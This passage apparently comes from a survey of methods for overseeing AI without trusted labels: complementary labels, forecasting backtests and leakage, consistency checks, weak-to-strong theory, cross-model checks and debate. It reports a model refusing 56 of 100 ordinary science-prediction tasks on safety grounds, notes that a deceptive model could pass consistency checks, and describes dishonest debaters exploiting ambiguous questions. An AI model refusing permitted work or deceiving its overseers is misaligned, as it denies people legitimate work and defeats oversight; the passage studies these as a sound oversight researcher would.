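Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on two tasks that resemble cases of divided expertise. In the finance task, a model reads a Japanese company's report and names its industry from a list of 16. In the medical task, it reads a paper's abstract and names the disease category. The table gives the estimated accuracy (%) and, in brackets, its typical error in percentage points. There were K − 1 rejections for every trusted label.

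| Test | Trusted labels only | Rejections only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, original set | 19.4 (7.1) | 10.8 (16.5) | 18.0 (6.5) |
| Finance, extended set | 21.7 (2.9) | 26.6 (5.9) | 22.6 (2.6) |
| Medical abstracts | 70.4 (1.0) | 68.8 (1.1) | 69.7 (0.7) |

Rejections alone provided almost no information on the small finance set. With 16 options and a model that is right about 20% of the time, it takes about 71 rejections to match one trusted label, and the test had only 15. On the medical task, rejections did nearly as well as trusted labels. Combining rejections with trusted labels gave the smallest error on all three sets.

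Yin and colleagues generated the verdicts from the existing answer keys instead of asking analysts or doctors, because collecting labels for tasks beyond the experts would have cost too much. The simulated specialists therefore never made a mistake, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how well real specialists would do.

The same scores can also guide the design of AI systems. In the programs ADAS and AFlow, a language model proposes ways to organise an agent, such as drafting several answers and then choosing among them, and uses each design's score to look for better ones. Yin and colleagues replaced the usual accuracy score with one based on complementary labels. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on GPQA, multiple-choice mathematics and the medical abstracts.

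This is encouraging, but the signal was weak. The search on GPQA used 88 questions. If each had one rejection and a design was right on 47% of them, its estimated accuracy would typically be off by 12 points. Yin and colleagues ran the searches with both the raw rate q and the converted estimate of A, then reported whichever did better, which gave their method two chances. With ADAS, the raw rate led to 47.2% on GPQA and the converted estimate to 42.4%, while on the medical abstracts the converted estimate did better, with 67.8% against 61.6%. They attribute the differences to greater noise in the converted estimate, but the conversion can't change which of two designs scores higher on the same labels. The cause may instead be luck in separate searches or how the search programs respond to the size of the scores.

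### When a specialist rejects the right answer

Real specialists will sometimes miss a case in their own field. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with four options, and each specialist fails to recognise one in ten of their own cases. About 250 questions go to the specialist who should say yes, and about 25 of those wrongly get a no.

- On the 750 correct rejections, the model chooses the rejected option 10% of the time, or 75 times.
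- On the 25 wrong rejections, the rejected option is the true answer, which the model chooses 70% of the time, or 17.5 times on average.

In total the model chooses the rejected option on 92.5 of the 775 rejections. This makes q about 0.881 and the estimated accuracy 64%, so a mistake that affects 25 questions in 1,000 costs the model six points. In general, if a share e of the rejections rule out the true answer, the estimate is

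A − e(KA − 1)

on average, assuming that the model is as accurate on those questions as on the others.

Such errors move every model's score the same proportion of the way towards 1/K, the score from guessing. As with random errors in an answer key, PGR stays the same on average but gets noisier. But a model that misses the same cases as the specialists would avoid the rejected option on those 25 questions, so its mistakes would not lower its score.

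Wrong yes verdicts are also a problem, because most questions lie outside the chosen specialist's field. If each specialist claims 5% of the cases that belong to other fields, about 37 of the roughly 262 yes verdicts, or one in seven, are wrong.

The best evidence on how often people reject the right answer comes from pictures of everyday things. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) showed crowd workers a picture and four labels, drawn at random from a list of 10 or 20, and asked them to choose any label that was wrong. The workers ruled out the true label between 2.8% and 5.2% of the time. On one ten-label set the rate was 3.9%, compared with 10% for someone choosing blindly. At 3.9%, the formula above would estimate the accuracy of a model that is right 70% of the time as 46%. Paid specialists should be more careful than crowd workers, but their questions would also be harder.

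The *CLImage* experiments also show that rejections are a poor substitute for trusted labels in training. On the ten-label set just mentioned, an image classifier trained on trusted labels reached 83%. The best training method reached 64% with one error-free rejection per picture, and 38% with one human rejection per picture. Worker errors explained most of the drop from 64% to 38%. So an experimenter who has only rejections can use them to score the supervisor and the student, but training on them would set the ceiling far too low.

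### Problems that fall between fields

The estimator assumes that exactly one option is right. Few open-ended tasks come with a list of options, though Yin and colleagues suggest that some can be given one. When an online service fails, for instance, the options can be its components, and the engineer responsible for each can say whether the fault lies there.

But suppose that one component sends dates with the day first and another expects the month first. Each engineer can truthfully say that their component meets its specification, so they all say the fault isn't in their component. The formula then treats whichever answer the experimenter collected as an ordinary rejection. Asking all the specialists about a small sample of questions would expose the problem, because exactly one should say yes to each question, and sometimes none or two will. With 16 fields, checking 100 questions this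 way takes up to 1,600 verdicts.

Research plans are harder still, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that complementary labels may not make sense for open-ended problems that are hard to turn into multiple-choice questions.

### Waiting for the answer

For a forecast, the outcome eventually supplies the label, so no expert needs to know it beforehand. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecaster's probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always saying 50% scores 0.25. The measure works for forecasters of any ability. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) used it to compare an AI system with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and found their scores indistinguishable.

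A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was, because events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. If the true chance is 80% on every question, a forecaster who always says 80% has a better expected Brier score than one who always says 70% (0.16 against 0.17, where lower is better), but detecting that difference reliably takes about 500 independent questions.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, say the gold standard for evaluating forecasters is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and score the answers once they have. The wait can last months or years, and developers may have replaced the model by then. Until the events resolve, an experimenter can check only whether the forecasts are consistent with one another. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes waiting as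 too slow for training, and instead trains models on events that took place after their original training data ends.

### Past events that the model may already know

Most researchers avoid the wait by backtesting, which means asking the model about past events as though they hadn't happened yet. This works only if the outcome stays hidden from the model, and Paleka and colleagues describe several ways it can leak.

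Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, but it is a rough guide. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described their meeting of 15 November. (The model may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a visit in October.)

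Search engines can also leak later information, even when the user restricts results to earlier dates. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic.

The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher puts the question to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the question has already resolved can deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in one published dataset were trivial for this kind of reason.

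Small leaks matter because good forecasters have similar scores. In *LEAF*, Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) had 47 specialists audit 500 forecasting tasks and found that the team's screening cut leakage of future information from 8.6% to 1.6%. If 8.6% of questions leaked and a model answered those perfectly, a true Brier score of 0.200 would fall to 0.183. At 1.6%, it would fall to only 0.197.

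In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tried to prevent most of these leaks when they scored current models. They posed 287 yes-or-no questions as of 1 July 2026, after the main training data ended for all eight models that could search for evidence. One question was whether the statistics office's first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter, published on 13 August, would exceed 0.6%. The models could search 20 million news pages captured before 1 July, as well as the live web. A separate language model, which saw neither the question nor the answer, screened the web pages and withheld the 16% that contained later information or had an unclear date.

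Wang, Wang and Deng convert the Brier score to an index on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The five best models scored 57 to 58, a spread of less than 0.01 in Brier score, so an 8.6% leak could easily have reordered them. On the 54 questions linked to the prediction market Polymarket, the best models did about as well as the market price. But on about a quarter of the questions overall, the models did worse on average than a constant 50% forecast.

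Leaks are still possible because most of the models came out after 1 July and some questions were written by people or programs that could see the outcome. None of the models scored above 55 without searching, which suggests that they didn't remember the outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, considers fresh events and questions about the real future a stronger control than trying to detect what a model has memorised.

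### Results from the laboratory

Experiments supply delayed labels for questions that specialists care about. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents by having them read descriptions of real experiments and rank the experiments by a result they can't see, such as the yields of 13 chemical reactions. Each agent had up to eight hours, a graphics processor and monitored web access. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random rankings.

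One hundred tasks came from papers published in 2025 and 2026, and 16 came from unpublished experiments. An agent could in principle find or remember the published results, which is why *SciPredict* (2026), an earlier test of the same ability, switched off web search. The unpublished results could not have leaked in either way.

On the published tasks, the average scores of the 13 model set-ups ranged from 0.23 to 0.48. Claude Opus 5.5, which refused 56 of the 100 tasks on safety grounds, scored highest. On the unpublished tasks, the eleven set-ups that completed at least nine of them scored between 0.21 and 0.41, and twelve of the thirteen did significantly better than chance. Scores varied widely between tasks. For one set of battery electrolytes, every model scored at least 0.89 at ranking them by conductivity, but none scored above 0.07 at ranking them by the range of voltages they withstand.

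Tu and colleagues also found that the models' rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). A supervisor who lacked the laboratory results and took this agreement as a sign of accuracy would have trusted the models too much.

Researchers could use hidden results like these to score an oversight method. For example, two models could argue about which electrolyte conducts better before a judge who isn't a chemist, and the laboratory measurement would show whether the judge was right. If expert chemists couldn't predict the measurement either, the label would also be beyond what experts could supply.

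The number of such labels depends on laboratory work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports a test on 35 unpublished research ideas, which took experts 103.4 hours per idea to carry out. The ideas yielded 33 usable comparisons, and a model picked the better-performing method in 21 of them (63.6%), which is too few to rule out guessing.

Experimental results also vary from run to run. *TasteVal* (2026) repeated 24 machine learning experiments nine times each with different random seeds and used the spread to estimate the error that even an ideal predictor would make. Tu and colleagues avoided comparing experiments with nearly equal results, where chance might have decided the order.

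### Choices whose alternative nobody sees

The laboratory measured every candidate in a set, so it is clear which one was best. Most real-world decisions can't be checked this way. If a company follows a model's advice and builds a factory in one town rather than another, it will learn how that factory does, but never how one in the other town would have done. A good result doesn't show that the advice was good, because the other town might have been better.

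Suppose a model recommends surgery for 500 patients, all have it, and 400 recover. If 420 would have recovered without surgery, the advice did harm, but the hospital's records wouldn't show it. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), a study of combining model forecasts with other sources, warns that better Brier scores don't establish better decisions. A model could accurately predict who will recover after surgery without helping to decide who should have it.

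Acting on a forecast can also invalidate its label. If a model warns that a bridge will probably collapse within a year and the city closes and repairs it, the bridge stands and the warning scores badly, though it might have scored well without the repair.

A randomised trial can show whether a model's advice helps on average, but not which individual recommendations were right. For example, doctors could follow the model's recommendation for a random half of their patients and their usual judgment for the rest, then compare recovery in the two groups. Such a trial is acceptable only when doctors are unsure which choice is better, and it needs many similar cases. For a single large decision, such as whether to deploy a new kind of AI system everywhere at once, there may be only one case.

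## What can be learned with no answer key at all?

For a decision that comes only once, or a forecast that resolves long after anyone needs it, no trusted label will be available in time. The experimenter can still compare the model's outputs with one another, with the supervisor's labels, or with a second model's outputs. Such comparisons can prove that a model has made a mistake. Concluding that an answer is right, or that a student has improved, takes further assumptions that nobody can check from the outputs.

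### Contradictions prove errors

A team can't win the football World Cup without getting through the group stage. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one number is wrong, and a person can see this without knowing anything about Argentina's players. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general test for models whose answers nobody can check.

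The test needs a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers, chosen so that whenever some questions stand in relation P, their true answers must stand in relation Q. A model f is consistent if, for all questions,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the football example, P is "the first event can't happen without the second" and Q is "the first probability is no higher than the second". People must be able to verify P and Q, but they don't need the true answers. If P holds and Q doesn't, at least one of the model's answers is wrong, but the check doesn't show which one.

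Checking a model's answers for contradictions can reveal little about its accuracy. Suppose an experimenter asks a model 500 yes-or-no questions along with the negation of each, and the model contradicts itself on 60 pairs. Each contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, and each of the other 440 pairs contains either none or two. The model is therefore wrong on between 60 and 940 of its 1,000 answers, so its accuracy is between 6% and 94%.

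### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

Chess is a good place to try this, because no person can judge the best engines' evaluations but the rules imply some simple equalities. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. It scores each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). They used four checks:

- **Rotation and reflection.** Only pawns and castling depend on which way the board faces. Without them, turning or reflecting the board should not change the score.
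- **Swapped colours.** If White gets Black's position and Black gets White's, the player in a given situation has the same prospects as before.
- **Forced move.** When a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- **Recommended move.** Playing the engine's own choice should barely change the evaluation, which already assumes best play.

The positions for the first check were randomly generated, and the others came from the middlegames of master-level games. The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

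| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Small differences between Leela's evaluations before and after a recommended move prove little, because the outcome becomes slightly more certain with each move. A difference of 0.5 is serious, since it separates a drawn position from one that the player wins half the time and draws otherwise. Leela's evaluations differed by that much on about 180 of the randomly generated boards. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once Black had played it, Leela gave Black a 0% chance, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

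More search reduced these differences, but slowly. Leela normally examined 400 positions before giving a score. When Fluri and colleagues raised this to 3,200, the share of recommended moves with a difference above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, and the share above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. If the share above 0.05 kept falling at this rate, cutting it from 6.5% to 0.65% would take nearly 80 times as much search as 3,200 positions.

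They also searched for failures deliberately. A genetic algorithm started with 1,000 random boards, kept those whose scores changed most when the board was turned by 180 degrees, swapped pieces between them, altered them at random, and repeated the process. With Leela examining 1,600 positions per score, the two scores differed by more than 0.5 for 0.05% of randomly generated boards, compared with 0.2% to 0.5% in three runs of the algorithm. As with KataGo, a low failure rate on ordinary positions is weak evidence of a low failure rate on positions chosen to cause failures.

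These checks are an easy way for an experimenter who uses an engine to produce labels to find some of the bad ones without a stronger engine, but they do not measure how good the engine is. Fluri and colleagues ran Stockfish with two evaluation methods, a modern neural network and an older hand-written formula, and gave the formula version about 50 times as much search so that both matched Leela's playing strength. The neural version had differences above 0.25 on 5.1% of recommended moves and the formula version on 1.6%. With the same amount of search as the neural version, the formula version would have lost a large majority of games to it, yet it failed this check about as often (4.4%).

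### Contradictory forecasts and legal judgments

The same 2023 study tested two language models on forecasts for years up to 2050. It asked each model about an event and its opposite, about the same event in different words, and about quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the 100-metre world record. A fourth check used Bayes' rule, which requires the chance of A times the chance of B given A to equal the chance of B times the chance of A given B, since both are the chance that A and B both happen. The table gives the share of cases with a violation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

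| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to answer each question with its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Same event, reworded | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| One-way quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 contradicted itself less than the older model, though only slightly less on Bayes' rule. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 to do well on one check, it nearly stopped failing that check but did no better on the others (last column). Since a developer can train against only a limited list of checks, this is a reason to keep some of them out of training, as experimenters do with trusted labels.

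In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects and to altered versions of them with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. People disagree about the right answer in many such cases, but under any reasonable view of the law, an extra crime shouldn't make bail easier to get.

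### Betting against a forecaster

Later work replaced these separate measures with a single one based on betting, in which the model's probabilities are prices at which anyone may buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. If the probabilities contradict one another, somebody can place a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that makes money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when no possible set of beliefs could produce those probabilities.

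Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on a share, measured against its usual variation z. In one case, a model gave these probabilities:

- z between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- z between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- z between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The first two forecasts should add up to the third, which is 0.8167, but they add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each of the first two events and sell a third of a unit on the last. The payouts always cancel, so the bettor keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011. The smallest correction that makes the forecasts agree is to raise each of the first two by that same amount and lower the third by it.

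Across the models tested, which included newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, this guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores, which can't be computed without outcomes, varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings largely agreed (rank correlation 0.91), although some models may have seen the outcomes in training. Andrews and Sarkar also applied the test to returns two, five and ten years ahead, for which no outcome exists yet.

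The measure depends heavily on how the experimenter asks the questions. Adding an irrelevant remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% increased GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions. Asking about all 14 events in one query almost removed them, which suggests that a model can make its numbers consistent when it sees them together. This may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two simple consistency checks across the outcomes of a single event. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes contradictions as the normal result when each question goes to the model separately.

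### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared forecasters' results on ten consistency checks with their accuracy once the outcomes were known. They used one set of questions from prediction sites and another that a language model wrote from news articles. The best single check was whether the chance of P times the chance of Q given P equals the chance of both. The size of a forecaster's violations on this check correlated with its Brier score at 0.92 on the first set and 0.71 on the second. For the check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to one, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, so more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate on the second set.

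These correlations are useful, but they come from a small group of models that differ in general ability, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also needed resolved questions to learn which checks were informative. They have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and using them before then means assuming that the correlations hold for longer forecasts and newer models.

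Making a forecaster more consistent is a different matter. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Moving both to 45% removes the contradiction and lowers the total Brier score whatever happens:

| Result | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| Wins by five points or more | 0.610 | 0.605 |
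| Wins by one to five points | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Anything else | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The repair is certain to improve the two forecasts taken together, though perhaps only slightly. One forecast can still get worse, as the second does if the candidate wins by six points. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that repaired GPT-4o-mini's answers in this way. The answers became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. Training for accuracy instead looks more promising. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which a model trained on the outcomes of past events also contradicted itself less, without being trained for consistency.

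### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster that always says 50% passes consistency checks that compare an event with its opposite, or two wordings of the same question. It would fail a check that compares the probability of two events happening together with the probability of each, because it gives 50% to all three, which is possible only if the events always coincide. But no set of consistency checks catches every bad forecaster. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%, whose probabilities are absurd but perfectly consistent, since all of them are 0 or 1 and they fit together.

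A less obvious case is a model that believes a party has an 80% chance of winning an election when the evidence supports 30%. If it derives its forecasts for the party's tax plan, its cabinet and its rivals from that belief, they can all be badly wrong and still pass every consistency check. De Finetti's theorem guarantees only that consistent forecasts match some possible set of beliefs, which may be false.

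A student that has thoroughly learned a supervisor's misconception will apply it everywhere, and so will seem more consistent than one that has only partly learned it. A model that deceives its overseers well would also give consistent answers. Fluri and colleagues accept that finding no consistency violations doesn't mean there are no faults.

### When disagreement with the supervisor measures improvement

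Consistency checks look for mistakes. A theorem about weak-to-strong training offers something more ambitious, a measure of how much the student has improved on its supervisor, without trusted labels. In Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the task is regression, which means predicting a number instead of choosing an answer. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the truth, and the disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. The theorem states that

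student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student disagrees with the supervisor's labels on 0.08 of the items. The student's error is then at least 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. An experimenter without trusted labels doesn't know the 0.30 but can measure the 0.08, and so knows that the student has improved on the supervisor by at most that much. The two errors must also add up to at least 0.08, because wherever the student and supervisor disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

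The theorem makes no assumption about what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. It does make four others:

1. The error is the squared difference.
2. The student picks its function from a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. This holds if the experimenter keeps the large model fixed and trains only a final linear layer, a weighted sum of the model's internal signals.
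3. The true function is in that set, so the student could represent the right answers if it had the right labels.
4. Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's labels over all possible questions.

The proof is geometric. Each function is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between the functions. The truth T lies in the convex set, the supervisor W may lie outside it, and the student S is the point in the set nearest to W.

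Now look at the angle at S in the triangle WST. If it were less than 90 degrees, a small step from S towards T would bring the student closer to W. That step would stay inside the set, because a convex set contains the whole line between any two of its points. But S is already the closest point, so the angle must be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared side opposite a right angle equals the sum of the other two squares, and a wider angle makes it larger still. So

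WT² ≥ WS² + ST²

WT² is the supervisor's error, WS² the disagreement and ST² the student's error. Subtracting WS² from both sides gives the theorem.

### The same disagreement can measure a loss

Nobody can check the third assumption from the outputs, as an invented example shows. A supervisor estimates the weights of two parcels from their descriptions, giving 5 kg and 2 kg. The descriptions mean the same thing to the student, so it has to give both parcels the same weight. The closest it can get to the supervisor's labels is 3.5 kg for each, a mean squared disagreement of (1.5² + 1.5²)/2 = 2.25.

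If both descriptions refer to one parcel that weighs 4 kg, the supervisor's error is (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5 and the student's is 0.25, an improvement of exactly 2.25, as the theorem predicts. But if they refer to two parcels that weigh 5 kg and 2 kg, the supervisor's error is 0, the student's is 2.25, and the disagreement measures how much worse the student is. The labels, the student's answers and the disagreement are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires the true weights.

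Charikar and colleagues saw this effect in simulations. When the weaker model supervised, the student's gain almost exactly equaled its disagreement with the supervisor. When the stronger model supervised, the disagreement instead matched the student's loss. The same happened when the simpler model supervised but both models had very little data in their earlier training, because the simpler model learned more from that data. A larger model is therefore not guaranteed to be the stronger one in the theorem's sense.

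Small departures from the third assumption can also remove the guarantee. Charikar and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem for a student that can only come close to the truth. With the same supervisor error and disagreement, if the best function in the student's set has an error of 0.001, following the steps of their proof raises the limit on the student's error from 0.22 to about 0.29. If the best function has an error of 0.01, the limit is about 0.47, which is higher than the supervisor's error, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. Training on a limited number of examples adds a term to the limit. This term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as many.

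These are worst cases, and the theorem did better in practice. On three sets of molecules, a student learned to predict properties such as solubility from the labels of much smaller models, and its gain again roughly matched the disagreement. Charikar and colleagues suggest using the theorem to choose the trained student with the smallest value of supervisor's error minus disagreement. This found the best student on two of the three datasets. On the third, it picked one with an error of 5.0 when another had 3.8. In several cases the value was negative, which is impossible for an error, so the simple version of the theorem clearly did not apply. Calculating the value also requires knowing the supervisor's error, which takes trusted labels to measure.

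The theorem also doesn't cover yes-or-no questions, which make up most of the weak-to-strong experiments. In regression, under the theorem's assumptions, a student that moves away from its supervisor always ends up closer to the truth. This can't simply carry over to yes-or-no questions, because there a student can also disagree with its supervisor by replacing a right answer with a wrong one. That is how the two invented students could both raise accuracy from 60% to 72% even though one disagreed with its supervisor on 12% of questions and the other on 32%.

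### Asking a second model

A second model can also supply a signal about individual answers. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have one model answer a question. They then score the answer by how improbable its words are under a second model. If the second model gives each word a probability of one half, the score is 2, and if it gives each a probability of 0.01, the score is 100. In their example, one model wrongly states that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the score is high because the other model gives "1942" a low probability.

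The experiments covered seven small open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and measured how well the score separated wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. The score's average AUROC on MMLU was 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model helped because a model can be confident and wrong, and its own uncertainty then gives no warning. The advantage was small on grade-school maths (0.62 against 0.58), and the first model's own uncertainty did slightly better on trivia questions without supporting text.

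The second model did not need to be much stronger, since some of the best checkers on MMLU were models of similar size from different families. But the signal failed when the two models shared gaps in knowledge. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia questions, AUROC was 0.42, so wrong answers tended to look less suspicious than right ones. Gorbett and Jana did not test a checker weaker than the model it checked, which is the case that matters most for overseeing a superhuman model.

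Models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but nobody could tell which one without an answer key.

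Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agreed on would be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. An answer they agree on is then right only 87% of the time. An experimenter who sees only the answers could notice that the models agree more often (82% of the time instead of 65%), but would probably take that as a sign of higher accuracy.

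Forecasts have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event surprises every forecaster, but the models' correlation is much higher than people's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the more accurate two models were, the more often they gave the same answer when both were wrong. If that continues, models will agree more often as they improve, and the mistakes that remain will be the ones a second model is least likely to flag.

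## Do methods that win on checkable tasks also win elsewhere?

Label-free checks are weak evidence of which answers are right, so researchers mostly compare oversight methods on tasks that have trusted labels. They hope the method that does best on these tasks will also do best on the tasks they care about, which lack such labels.

We can state this hope precisely. Let P(m) be the score of method m on the proxy tasks, and let U(m) be the score it would get on an uncheckable task if somebody had the answers. The claim is that for any two methods a and b,

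P(a) > P(b) ⇒ U(a) > U(b)

The claim is only that the methods rank in the same order on both tasks. If they do, a researcher who picks the proxy winner has picked the best method, even though every method may do far worse on the uncheckable task. But nobody can compute U, so nobody can compare the two orders. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the same point about training. If developers train an agent on an easily checked task and hope it will also do well on one that people can't evaluate, they have no direct way to measure whether it does.

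Researchers can test whether a method's success carries over from one checkable domain to another. They use the labels from all but one domain to choose a method, then score it on the domain they left out.

### An example with one domain left out

Suppose a researcher has three methods and four domains, with these invented PGRs:

| Method | Reading | Medicine | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
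| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

If code is left out, A has the best average on the other three domains (0.73, against 0.50 for B and 0.40 for C), but the order reverses when the methods are scored on the code labels, with C best and A worst. If any other domain is left out, A has the best average on the remaining three and also wins on the one left out.

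Picking the method with the best average therefore works for three of the four domains. With only four trials, a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99% would fit this result, so it doesn't show that A has a 75% chance of being the best method on an uncheckable task. The rate also applies only if the uncheckable task is like a random draw from the same pool of domains, and the task may be more like code than like the other three. Averages over all four domains would hide the problem, because A still comes first with 0.60.

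### Debate on nine tasks

In the Google DeepMind paper *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made the widest comparison of this kind for debate. They turned nine datasets into two-option questions and sampled 128 from each dataset. The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

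In three of the tasks, the debaters saw an article that the judge did not, as in the QuALITY experiments. Five others used text questions on subjects such as logic, maths and common misconceptions, and withheld nothing from the judge, who lacked only skill or knowledge. The ninth used questions with images. GPQA had two versions, one in which the debaters could quote from an expert's explanation that the judge could not see, and one in which nobody had the explanation.

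Debate beat consultancy on all the types of task when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. (The paper's text and its appendix disagree about whether the difference on the image questions was statistically significant.) Compared with a judge who simply answered the question alone, debate did well in some cases and badly in others:

| Judge | Article withheld | Text questions, nothing withheld |
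|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | no better than alone | worse than alone |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | better | worse than alone |

Results on the first type of task support ranking debate above the unaided judge with some confidence, but those in the second column don't. The only positive result there has a p-value of 0.037, which is weak evidence when it is one of four comparisons. Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, since Gemma may be too weak to follow a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 has no stronger model to learn from. They conclude that debate has either a small advantage or none on these tasks. All the judges did better when they could read the article themselves than with any kind of help.

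Debate also failed for different reasons in different domains. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. In half of the 12 questions about misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had found a reading that suited its answer. Training judges in logic might fix the logical errors but would do little about the ambiguous questions.

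Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate carried over when the article was withheld, but on the text questions, judge accuracy varied little between weak and strong debaters.

A ranking of methods found with model judges also may not hold for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3%, based on their prior beliefs, to 57.6%. Results for weaker language models ranged from significant improvements to losses in accuracy. The paper also claims that the benefit for people carried over to related subtopics, but the p-value for that gain is 1.0, so it is not evidence of transfer.

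### When the ranking depends on how often the model is right

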